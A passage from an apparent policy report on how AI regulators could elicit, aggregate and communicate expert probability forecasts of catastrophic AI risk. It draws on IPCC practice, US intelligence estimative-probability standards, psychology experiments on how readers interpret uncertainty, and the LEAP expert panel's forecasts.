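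These choices came before the sixth assessment. After it, the US government's sea-level task force lowered the top of its range of scenarios from 2.5 to 2.0 metres, citing the new IPCC results. New Zealand's sea-level programme publishes separate medium- and low-confidence projections and describes the low-confidence set as "extreme, but plausible" (NZ SeaRise's *Shared socioeconomic pathways*). The Hong Kong Observatory's *Global Climate Projections* page gives the likely ranges as numbers and mentions the low-confidence scenario in a sentence.

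In the better examples, scientists describe the range and their confidence in it, and officials who answer to the public decide how much caution a given project needs. The IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans made this division of labour explicit by advising people who build critical infrastructure to consider values above the likely range, including results from expert elicitation. The same division would suit AI. A regulator could use the middle of a panel's range to set routine reporting duties, and the low-confidence upper end to decide how to regulate a model whose release can't be undone.

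However, the IPCC calculated the low-confidence range only for low and very high emissions, because there were too few studies of anything in between. Current policies lead to emissions between those levels, so planners lack the range for the emissions they are most likely to face.

### What the method needs

Authors need a body of published research to rate evidence and agreement. IPCC authors draw on decades of papers that other scientists have reviewed and tried to contradict. Much of the evidence about frontier AI comes from tests that companies run on their own unreleased models, and a panel can't write a traceable account of results that readers aren't allowed to see. A regulator that can demand test results could close part of this gap, at least for its own panel.

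Climate scientists also have physical models. Their ice-sheet models give conflicting results, but they follow known laws of motion and heat, and researchers can compare them with about 25 years of satellite measurements. No comparable model uses an AI system's test scores to predict how many people an attacker might kill with its help. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that even for sea level, expert probabilities are valuable mainly when researchers can check the experts' judgement against known data, which is difficult for processes that nobody has observed. AI catastrophes are a clearer example of such processes than changes in ice sheets are.

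The climate assessment process would also be too slow for decisions about releasing AI models. The physical-science volumes of the fifth and sixth assessments came out eight years apart, and each draft went through several rounds of review. That pace is tolerable for projecting sea level in 2100, but a regulator deciding whether to let a company release a model has weeks, and the model would be obsolete long before an eight-year assessment was finished.

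Most estimates of catastrophic AI risk would not qualify for a likelihood under the IPCC's rules. Because the processes are poorly understood, the IPCC would report limited evidence and low agreement and explain why. A regulator still has to decide what to do, and the IPCC's handling of ice-sheet estimates is a workable compromise. The IPCC published the elicited numbers where decision-makers would see them, labelled them low confidence, and kept them apart from the results it trusted more. An AI regulator can do the same without a large literature or a physical model. The panel only has to sort its estimates by how well the evidence supports them before anyone combines them.

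## Estimative probability and dissent in intelligence agencies

A regulator deciding whether to let a company release an AI model would be in a position closer to an intelligence analyst's than to a climate scientist's. Climate scientists can take years to agree on a likelihood, but analysts often have days, their sources may be lying, and an official may order a military raid based on what they write. American intelligence agencies have argued since the 1960s over whether to state judgements in words or numbers. They also customarily print a minority's view next to the majority's, which most forecast panels do not.

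### From Kent's words to percentages

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-aligned neighbours "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that wrote it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) proposed attaching a number to each phrase analysts used for likelihood. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio 2014) reproduces the scale. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10. "Probably not" meant about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%. No phrase covered a chance between 12% and 20%. Kent called the analysts who distrusted such scales "poets"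 and those who wanted them "mathematicians".

The Defense Intelligence Agency went further in January 1976, when it began printing percentages next to the judgements in some of its reports under pressure from the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Ellsworth. It also printed a letter from A to C to show the analyst's confidence in the source material. Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, thought analysts should be able to give numerical probabilities, as weather forecasters did every day.

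The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, and few liked the letters. With so few replies, the survey mainly shows what interested readers thought, but the agency acted on it. From July 1976 it gave a percentage for every major judgement in one of its main report series and dropped the letters. The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years longer.

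Marchio found no definitive explanation for why the experiment ended, but the most important reason seems to be that its sponsors left, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. None of the 97 writers and readers of intelligence interviewed for a study published in April 1977 mentioned the experiment as an example to follow. An analyst who had worked on the reports blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track whether its judgements came true. Weather forecasters, whose use of percentages the agency had copied, can check their forecasts the next day.

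Some analysts also feared that a percentage would look more precise than their evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, answer that a percentage states a belief, which a person can hold on thin evidence. Suppose an analyst can choose to win a prize either if a certain foreign leader loses power this year or if a marble drawn at random from an urn is red. If 30 of the urn's 100 marbles are red and the analyst prefers the urn, the analyst must think the leader's chance of losing power is at most 30%. Varying the number of red marbles until the analyst has no preference reveals the analyst's probability. This method shows that analysts have a probability to report, but not that readers will treat it with the right amount of doubt.

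### Seven bands and an undefined scale

The false estimates of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war revived the question. Congress required the agencies to express uncertainty properly, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The directive did not attach percentages to words until ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the version that ODNI still publishes with small amendments. Analysts must choose from one of two sets of seven terms. The table shows the first set beside the probability yardstick that British government analysts use.

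| US term | Probability | UK term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

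The American probability bands share endpoints, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who estimates 22% has to pick the neighbouring term that fits better, and no term covers exactly even odds.

Neither scale helps much with the harms that worry AI regulators most. The American scale starts at 1%, and the British one puts everything up to 5% in a single band, so a regulator who has to tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk needs numbers. Friedman and Zeckhauser made the same complaint about an earlier American scale, on which "remote" could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. An official who took the term to cover 0–10% and planned for the midpoint would assume 5%, which may be far too high.

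Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, as the IPCC does. Unlike IPCC authors, American analysts may pair any confidence level with any likelihood, but they must state the two in separate sentences because senior readers had found the combination confusing.

Splitting the sentence did not settle what confidence means. A 2019 research paper, which ODNI (2024) released after a freedom-of-information request, describes years of revised guidance that left the agencies with "more questions than answers". Most agreed on three levels (high, moderate and low) but not on how to choose between them. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper asks readers to vote on four options: improve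 the guidance, rebuild the scale, replace it or do nothing. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, likewise write that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define confidence.

Part of the trouble is that the same evidence affects both probability and confidence. The 2019 paper gives the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, but has low confidence in that judgement. The paper calls this nonsensical, since only strong evidence could make an invasion almost certain. Low confidence can make sense when the estimate is that a rare event won't happen. Someone who knows nothing about Sylvania can still give an invasion tomorrow almost no chance, because invasions are rare. Low estimates of AI catastrophe may also rest mostly on the rarity of catastrophes, so a panel should state whether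 a low figure comes from evidence about the model or from a lack of evidence.

### How agencies record dissent

A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' joint written judgement on a question. Agency representatives negotiate the text, and an agency that can't accept a judgement may have its own view printed. Older estimates put these dissents in footnotes, and newer ones usually print them in the main text with the agency's name and reasons.

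The best-known examples of dissent are in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy aluminium tubes that might work in centrifuges for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the case compelling. The Energy Department, which has the government's centrifuge specialists, agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme but thought the tubes were probably for something else. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that the tubes had been for rockets and that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

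If the agencies had published only their median probability, readers would have seen neither dissent. Because the dissents appeared with names and reasons, readers could see which evidence was in doubt and which specialists doubted it. The dissents did not prevent the war, so recording disagreement does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

Directive 203 requires analysts to bring significant differences between agencies to readers' attention. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) interviewed officials and former analysts for *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, and one said that the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, records dissent really well. But the estimates record differences between agencies, not within them, and usually in words, so readers can't tell whether the dissenters would say 10% or 40%. Analysts' other habits also work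 against recording dissent. Friedman and Zeckhauser studied nearly 400 declassified estimates for *Assessing Uncertainty* and concluded that analysts' methods tend to aim at eliminating uncertainty when they should be assessing it.

Forecast panels publish the spread of their estimates but often not who disagrees or why. An AI regulator could let any group of panellists whose estimate is far from the aggregate add a short dissent giving their probability and the reason for it.

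### The estimates for Abbottabad

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. At a meeting in March, President Obama heard several estimates of the probability that he was there. According to the accounts that Friedman and Zeckhauser draw on, the head of the CIA team on the case said 95%, the senior CIA official Michael Morell said 60%, and most of the others said about 80%, though some went as low as 40% or even 30%. Obama complained of getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and reportedly concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

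Friedman and Zeckhauser use the reasoning behind the arithmetic mean to argue that the president should have received one number. An official who finds 40% and 80% equally believable and must decide now should act as if the chance were 60%. Using a lower figure gives the 40% estimate extra weight without a reason.

The plain average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount the lowest figure, because it came from a "red team" that had orders to argue against the evidence, and without it the average is 78%. They suspect that the president gave the low estimates too much weight, and note that people often retreat to 50% when a question is complicated. John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that Obama meant 50% as an estimate of the odds. Obama later complained about "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", which supports Kay's reading that the president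 meant he didn't know. Either way, 50% is a poor summary of the views of advisers who mostly thought bin Laden was there.

They also warn against building caution into probabilities. A cautious analyst would lower the chance that a raid will find its target but raise the chance of a terrorist attack, so the reader could not tell whether an estimate had been raised or lowered. An AI regulator should ask its panel for honest probabilities and apply its caution when it decides how much risk to accept.

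The case for averaging depends on everyone having seen the same evidence. Morell said that the advisers had, and that they differed because of past experience, which in Morell's case included the mistaken estimates about Iraq. When people hold separate evidence, an average can mislead. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's example, one analyst learns that a country is secretly importing arms and another learns of unannounced air force exercises. Someone who knew both facts would probably think war more likely than either analyst does. Extremizing tries to correct for this with a formula, but sharing the evidence is better when possible. On an AI panel, a company's employees may know of test results that outsiders have not seen, so the regulator should give those results to every panelist before averaging their forecasts.

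Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report how far their estimate might move within a set time, instead of giving a vague confidence level. Suppose analysts estimate a 70% chance that bin Laden is at a suspected location. If they have exhausted every source, a president gains little by waiting. If an operation under way has a 35% chance of confirming that he is there and a 15% chance of ruling it out, waiting may be worth the risk. A regulator would get the same information by asking its panel which finding would change their forecasts most.

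Their argument for a single figure is convincing when an official has to decide immediately, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the individual estimates. Someone has to decide how much weight the red team deserves, and if analysts do that in private, the official can't check it. A regulator could ask for the single figure and also keep the separate estimates and the reasons for them. Bin Laden was in the compound when American forces raided it in May 2011, but one outcome can't show whether 60% or 95% was the better estimate.

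### A market for secret forecasts

In 2010 the agencies began two experiments with forecasts from large groups. The first was the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network open only to people with clearance. Participants traded shares in events. If a share pays 1 point when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date and nothing otherwise, a price of 0.60 implies a probability of about 60%. The market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020.

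The second was a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which the agencies' research arm, IARPA, funded from 2010 to 2015. Research teams competed to collect and combine probabilities from volunteers, who stated a number instead of trading. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters to resist common biases and start from base rates, had them work in teams, and gave more weight to those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters. Its forecasts were also more accurate than the classified market's, by 25–30% according to Ciocca and her coauthors, who took the figure from an interview with Tetlock.

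It is harder to determine whether the market beat ordinary intelligence analysis, because reports rarely contain numerical probabilities that can be scored. To get around this, Stastny and Lehner (2018) turned judgements from classified reports into 99 questions and put them on the market. They also asked five experienced analysts who had not written the reports to read them and estimate the probability that each report implied. The market's forecasts were on average 11.4 percentage points closer to the truth than these estimates. The market had newer information than the reports, but its advantage was no larger for older reports, which suggests that newer information was not the main reason.

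Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the study may have measured the readers more than the reports. The readers had given their own forecast on each question before they opened the report, and Mandel doubted that they could then put it out of mind. Their own forecasts and their estimates of what the reports implied had a correlation of 0.52. Mandel then compared the Brier scores, for which lower is better:

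| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Five people working alone did about as well as the market. After reading the reports, they did slightly better than the market, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Their estimates of what the reports implied scored about the same as answering 50% to every question. The reports' forecasts may have been poor, or readers may have been unable to recover a probability from the wording. There is some evidence for the second explanation, because in 22 of the 83 cases where at least two people read the same report for the same question, their estimates of what it implied were 50 percentage points or more apart.

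Mandel also noted that market participants choose their questions, update whenever they like and learn how they did, while analysts writing reports usually can't do any of this. A fairer trial would give both groups the same questions and have the analysts answer with either numbers or the directive's seven terms. Mandel concluded that the study neither confirmed nor ruled out an advantage for the market. An AI regulator that wants to know whether a panel forecasts better than its own staff should therefore have the staff record numerical forecasts on the same questions from the start.

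### Why the forecasts went unused

One person interviewed by Samotin and her coauthors estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total. None of the interviewees knew of any report that used forecasts from ACE's method. No agency ran the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council took it over and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that a research agency should not run a working system.

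Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence and knew these projects. They sorted the answers under five possible obstacles, and an answer could fall under more than one. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews, officials' lack of interest in 56%, and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were in 48%. Difficulty using the platforms and difficulty following their methods each came up in 8%.

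Analysts had little to gain from citing the market and some reason to avoid it, because it gave a junior analyst's view the same standing as a senior one's and kept a record of who had been wrong. No office was responsible for putting the forecasts into reports. "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible," one interviewee said. Another had assumed that the participants were bored people without a real job.

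The officials' lack of interest is a more serious objection to forecasting itself. One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Others thought the organisers had picked questions that were easy to score over questions officials were facing. One said readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which neither project collected systematically. An AI regulator can avoid part of this problem by first working out which probabilities would change its decision, then asking only about those.

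Most of the interviewees who blamed a lack of interest thought a single senior sponsor could solve it. They expected analysts to supply the crowd's forecast if an undersecretary asked to see it in every briefing. Most of the 25 interviewees also favoured requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, though a few expected analysts to treat the rule as a formality.

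The researchers found many interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so analysts who had looked at the market and found it useless were less likely to be in the sample. The key question was also how to make new initiatives permanent, not why the old ones had failed, which may have encouraged answers about sponsors and mandates.

### Cosmic Bazaar and the American successors

The British government launched a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Participants state probabilities directly, as in ACE, and the platform ranks them by accuracy. By April 2021, about 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, and by November the total had reached 19,000. Ciocca and colleagues consider it a model for the United States because it drew so many participants from across government. But the American market collected ten times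 as many forecasts, and hardly any reports used them. Cosmic Bazaar's figures show that officials like to forecast, but not whether ministers read the results.

The National Intelligence Council tried again in 2022 with INFER. A University of Maryland laboratory and a private company opened its public platform that February and planned two more for government staff. Its first topics included AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. INFER does not seem to have made crowd forecasts a routine part of intelligence work. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for the administration that took office in January 2025, urged ODNI to "resume" its work on crowd forecasting and blamed internal politics for earlier failures. It proposed that an outside research centre, such as the RAND Forecasting Initiative, run a new pilot and that officials help write the questions.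 In 2026 the most regular forecasts about AI come from LEAP, whose organisers work outside government.

### What the practice depends on

Probabilities have been most useful in intelligence work when analysts explained them and a senior official wanted them. The Pentagon's percentages appeared because Ellsworth kept asking for something better than vague phrases, and they faded after he and Wilson left. Obama received numbers on Abbottabad because the decision could not wait and bin Laden's presence was the main question. He found them confusing largely because nobody had first worked out why they differed.

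An AI regulator could meet the first condition by paying panellists to write down their reasons and giving them the evidence its own staff have seen. Intelligence analysts who brief a president have security clearances and share files, but outside forecasters would need a legal way to see confidential test results. Without one, they would have to rely on public sources such as press releases.

The second condition is harder to create. Intelligence agencies brief the president every day, so forecasts have a regular place and an official who may ask about them. AI regulators have no comparable routine, and a decision about a particular model may come up only a few times a year. The panel's questions should therefore come from the officials who will sign those decisions, and those officials should have to record their assessment of the answers.

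## How readers interpret words, numbers and ranges

Officials need to understand a panel's answer before they can weigh it. Sherman Kent's colleagues interpreted their own phrase "a serious possibility" in very different ways. Psychologists have since tested how readers interpret probability words, numbers, ranges and open disagreement. Most of their subjects were members of the public, though a few studies used intelligence analysts, climate scientists or insurers. None of these experiments concerned AI.

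### Probability words

On the IPCC's scale, "very likely" means a probability above 90%. David Budescu and his colleagues asked more than 11,000 members of the public in 24 countries what probabilities sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. According to Fordham University's news site, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and only a small minority gave an answer above 90%. In every country, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the word, the share of readers who interpreted the most extreme terms correctly doubled, though most may still have been wrong.

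Budescu worried that the IPCC's message "would be diluted", as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. An AI regulator would more often have the opposite problem, because most of its statements would concern small probabilities. Readers who interpret "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than intended will overestimate the risk.

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues tried changing the scale to suit the readers. They asked about 350 Americans for the lowest, best and highest probability they associated with each of four terms. They turned each person's three numbers into a triangle showing how well the term fits each probability, from 0 at the lowest and highest values to 1 at the best. If someone gives 0%, 10% and 30% for "very unlikely", a probability of 20% has a fit of one half. The researchers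 averaged the triangles for each term and assigned each probability to the term that fitted it best.

| Term | IPCC | Scale built from readers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0–15% |

They then tested both scales on British and Australian members of the public, who read IPCC sentences with the IPCC's table available. Only 27% of the British readers' best estimates fell within the IPCC's bands. The Australian figure was similar or slightly higher. (The published average of 25% lies outside its confidence interval of 29–38%, so one of these numbers must be a misprint.) The new scale was clearly better, raising the rate to 43%, but most estimates still fell outside its bands. Picking numbers at random would score about 22% on the IPCC's bands and 25% on the new ones.

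Ho and her coauthors repeated the exercise with professionals, building a scale from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and testing it on 27 British ones. The British analysts' readings matched the new scale 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American scale, which uses the same bands as Directive 203. However, the whole advantage came from "remote chance" and "almost certain". Without those two phrases, the American scale scored 81% and the new one 79%. The test was also unfair to the American scale, because analysts could choose only multiples of ten, so hardly any answer could fall in its 1–5% band for "remote chance".

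About three-quarters of the British analysts put "remote chance" at 10% or below, but the average was 17%, so the remaining quarter must have averaged nearly 40%. If officials' interpretations vary as much as these analysts' did, a regulator that uses the phrase for a 1% risk of a catastrophe will badly mislead some of them.

Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors and found that even their probability ranges for likelihood terms only partly matched the official ones. The IPCC authors also gave wider ranges when a term appeared beside "medium confidence" than beside "high confidence". A regulator that rates likelihood and confidence separately should therefore print the probability itself, because readers may otherwise interpret a likelihood term differently depending on the confidence rating.

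### Ranges and trust

Officials may fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them the public's trust. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, all lay readers. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, and others also saw either a numerical range or a sentence saying that it could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

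| Average trust in | Figure alone | Figure with range | Figure with verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| The writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across the first four experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers told that the rate was 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" saw the figure as less certain than readers told only 3.9%, but trusted it about as much.

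The format of a range may affect readers' trust. The third experiment used a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Giving the central figure with both ends of the range did not noticeably reduce trust. Giving the range alone, or writing "±99,000", reduced it by about half a point. The ± sign did not significantly reduce trust in the next experiment, on migration, so the evidence against it is weak. Adding the word "estimated" did not make readers see the number as less certain.

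Readers noticed that a range was there but hardly registered its width. In the second experiment, van der Bles and her coauthors halved or doubled the range, and this did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. The public might therefore react much the same way to a 1% risk with a range of 0.5–2% as to one with a range of 0.01–30%. The regulator should explain the width in words, for example by writing that the highest estimate is 3,000 times the lowest.

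The migration experiment is encouraging for a subject as contested as AI. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the official figures less, but seeing a range affected them no differently from other readers. However, all five experiments concerned present or past facts that an agency had measured. Readers may react worse to a range around a forecast, especially one for an event that has never happened.

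### Experts who contradict each other

Suppose two advisers estimate the risk of a flood. They might agree that it lies between 0.5% and 2%, or one might say 0.5% and the other 2%. The lowest and highest figures are the same, but people often react differently. In three studies reported in *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people generally preferred sources who agreed on something vague to sources who contradicted each other, and judged the contradictory ones less credible. Smithson suggests that conflict makes people suspect the sources and forces them to disagree with at least one.

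When the outcome was bad, people's preferences shifted to an almost even split between vague and conflicting sources, although they still found the conflicting ones less credible. AI catastrophe is a bad outcome, so publishing a panel's disagreement might make the experts somewhat less credible without making the public more averse to the option in question.

Recent experiments with lay readers have given mixed results about how general the effect is. Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, asked 100 British and American adults to imagine decisions such as whether to buy a new medicine. Some read that two bloggers both put its success rate at 30–70%, and others that one blogger said 30% and the other 70%. Across the decisions, readers rated the bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 when the bloggers agreed and 24 when they conflicted. On average, readers found the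 uncertain option as attractive as a known 45% chance of success when the bloggers agreed, and a known 38% chance when they conflicted.

In contrast, *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (2025) describes an experiment with monetary gambles in which people treated conflicting and vague odds alike when comparing either with a small certain payment. They strongly preferred vague odds only when choosing between the two. This suggests that a regulator's readers might not mind the conflict, since they would see only one version of a forecast, although each person in the blogger experiment also saw only one kind of information and the gap still appeared.

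Credentials make conflicting sources more credible, but they don't close the gap with agreeing sources that have the same credentials. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues told 120 people, after they had read the conflicting claims, that both sources were doctors. Average credibility rose from 39 to 55, level with that of bloggers who agreed but had no credentials. When 195 people judged sources with the same credentials in both conditions, agreeing doctors scored 62 and conflicting doctors 51, a gap about as wide as for sources without credentials.

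### How insurers price disagreement

Insurers are closer to regulators than lay readers are, because they too have to act on experts' estimates of rare disasters. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 French actuaries. They charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and more still when the uncertainty came from experts who disagreed.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, then ran a similar test with 80 American insurers, about two-thirds of them actuaries. Each insurer set a price for covering a home against a $100,000 loss from fire, flood or hurricane, on the advice of two modelling firms. The average prices for one year were:

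| What the two firms said | Average premium |
|---|---|
| Both said 1% | $1,281 |
| Both said between 0.5% and 2% | $1,596 |
| One said 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 |

Cabantous and her coauthors conclude that insurers dislike uncertainty about probabilities, but much of the increase in premiums could come from averaging. The arithmetic mean of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which makes the expected loss $1,250 instead of $1,000. An insurer who added the same 28% margin as in the 1% case would charge about $1,600, almost exactly what the insurers charged for the range. The researchers tried to adjust for this but mistakenly put the expected loss at $1,125. With the correct figure, the margin above expected loss, using arithmetic means, is $857 for the range and $823 for the conflict, compared with $632 when both firms said 1%. Insurers may therefore still dislike uncertainty, but less than the published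 figures suggest.

The insurers' prices differed by only 4.5% between a range and a conflict, which could easily be due to chance. For house fires, they charged 8% less when the firms conflicted. However, all 26 insurers who heard both firms say 1% for fire considered them competent, compared with only 15 of the 25 who heard them contradict each other. For floods and hurricanes, disagreement made no significant difference to the firms' reputation. The researchers suggest that insurers expect experts to agree about house fires, because there is plenty of data on them, but not about hurricanes.

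Catastrophic AI risk is more like hurricanes than fire in this respect. Officials who know how little evidence there is will probably accept that competent experts disagree. A minister new to the subject may react to disagreement as the insurers did with fire, so staff should explain why the evidence allows different answers before presenting those answers.

### One AI risk statement in four versions

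Suppose a regulator asks ten panellists how likely it is that someone will use a new model for a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage within a year of its release. Six say 2% and four say 20%, which gives an arithmetic mean of about 9%. The regulator could report this in four ways:

| Version | Statement |
|---|---|
| A word | Such an attack is very unlikely. |
| A number | The probability of such an attack is 9%. |
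| A number with a range | The probability is 9%, and the panellists' estimates run from 2% to 20%. |
| Two camps | Six of the ten panellists say 2%, because the model's safeguards have held in every test. Four say 20%, because attackers got past the safeguards of earlier models within weeks. The average is 9%. |

The phrase "very unlikely" is a worse choice than a number or a range for any decision. It fits a 9% forecast on both the IPCC's scale and the American one, but the Canadian analysts in Ho's study thought, on average, that it best described a chance of about 25%. Regulators also couldn't compare it with a numerical threshold for acting.

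The single number can be compared with a threshold, and readers will probably misread it less badly than a word. But no panellist's own estimate is 9%, and readers can't tell that from the number alone. Readers in van der Bles's study saw figures without a range as more certain than figures with one.

If the public reacts to forecasts as it does to official statistics, adding the range would probably reduce trust only slightly. But the range does not show that the panel is split, and readers could easily think that each of the ten panellists is unsure and would accept anything from 2% to 20%. The wording should at least make clear, as it does here, that the range comes from different people's estimates.

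The two-camp version is the most useful to an official because it shows the need to check whether the safeguards will hold for longer than earlier ones did. Its main drawback is that it reduces the experts' credibility, though most of the evidence for this comes from lay readers. Zhu and her colleagues tested the effect of credentials but not of reasons, so it remains uncertain whether explaining the disagreement would restore the experts' standing. Readers may also side with whoever sounds surest. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs*, found that people gave extra weight to sources who expressed certainty. If one camp had said that an attack was impossible, the regulator should have asked it for a probability above zero before publishing its view.

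Officials should therefore see both camps' forecasts alongside the average. A public summary can lead with the average and its range, then give each camp's reasons underneath. Both documents should use the same figures. A regulator could test the versions by showing each one to a random quarter of its officials, then asking what probability they took from it and what they would do. The test could be small, since Ho and colleagues needed only 61 analysts for their second study.

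## What expert panels have forecast about AI

Most of the probabilities of AI harm that a regulator could cite today come from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, co-led the team that won the American intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament. Ezra Karger, its research director, compares the institute's work to the inflation surveys that central banks follow. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he argues that a reference set of probabilities makes it much easier for people to discuss their disagreements about catastrophic risk.

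The institute's studies share designers and methods, and most of their superforecasters come from the same few tournaments. Agreement between two of its studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies by unrelated groups.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to question the panel every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, of whom 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work at AI companies and 68 are economists. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

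The researchers sought the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed about 4,000 people, of whom 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. Others joined on the recommendation of people already invited. Of the experts who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, which barely changed the results. However, reweighting can't correct for traits nobody recorded, such as how much the people who ignored the invitation worried about AI.

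Experts receive $2,000 for a year of surveys, and superforecasters receive $1,000. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, measured with scoring rules, and for the best written reasons. The median expert spends 44 minutes on five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes. An accuracy prize is a weak incentive on a question about 2050, because the panellist would wait decades to collect it. For some hard-to-score questions, the institute instead asks members to predict what the panel will say in a few years. This method caused the wording error described at the end of this section.

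The panel's medians don't show how widely the experts disagreed. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more. Across all the questions that asked for ranges, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%.

Profession explains little of this disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, not many more than chance would produce. A regulator that wants to hear from both optimists and pessimists should therefore choose experts by what they have forecast, because an even mix of economists and computer scientists won't guarantee that both views are represented.

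### The risk forecasts of 2026

In the 2026 survey that included questions about restrictions on AI releases, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance and the median member of the public 35%.

The experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event ever happens, there is a 25% chance it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance it happens by 2035. Multiplying the experts' median for each date by their median probability that the event ever happens gives an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

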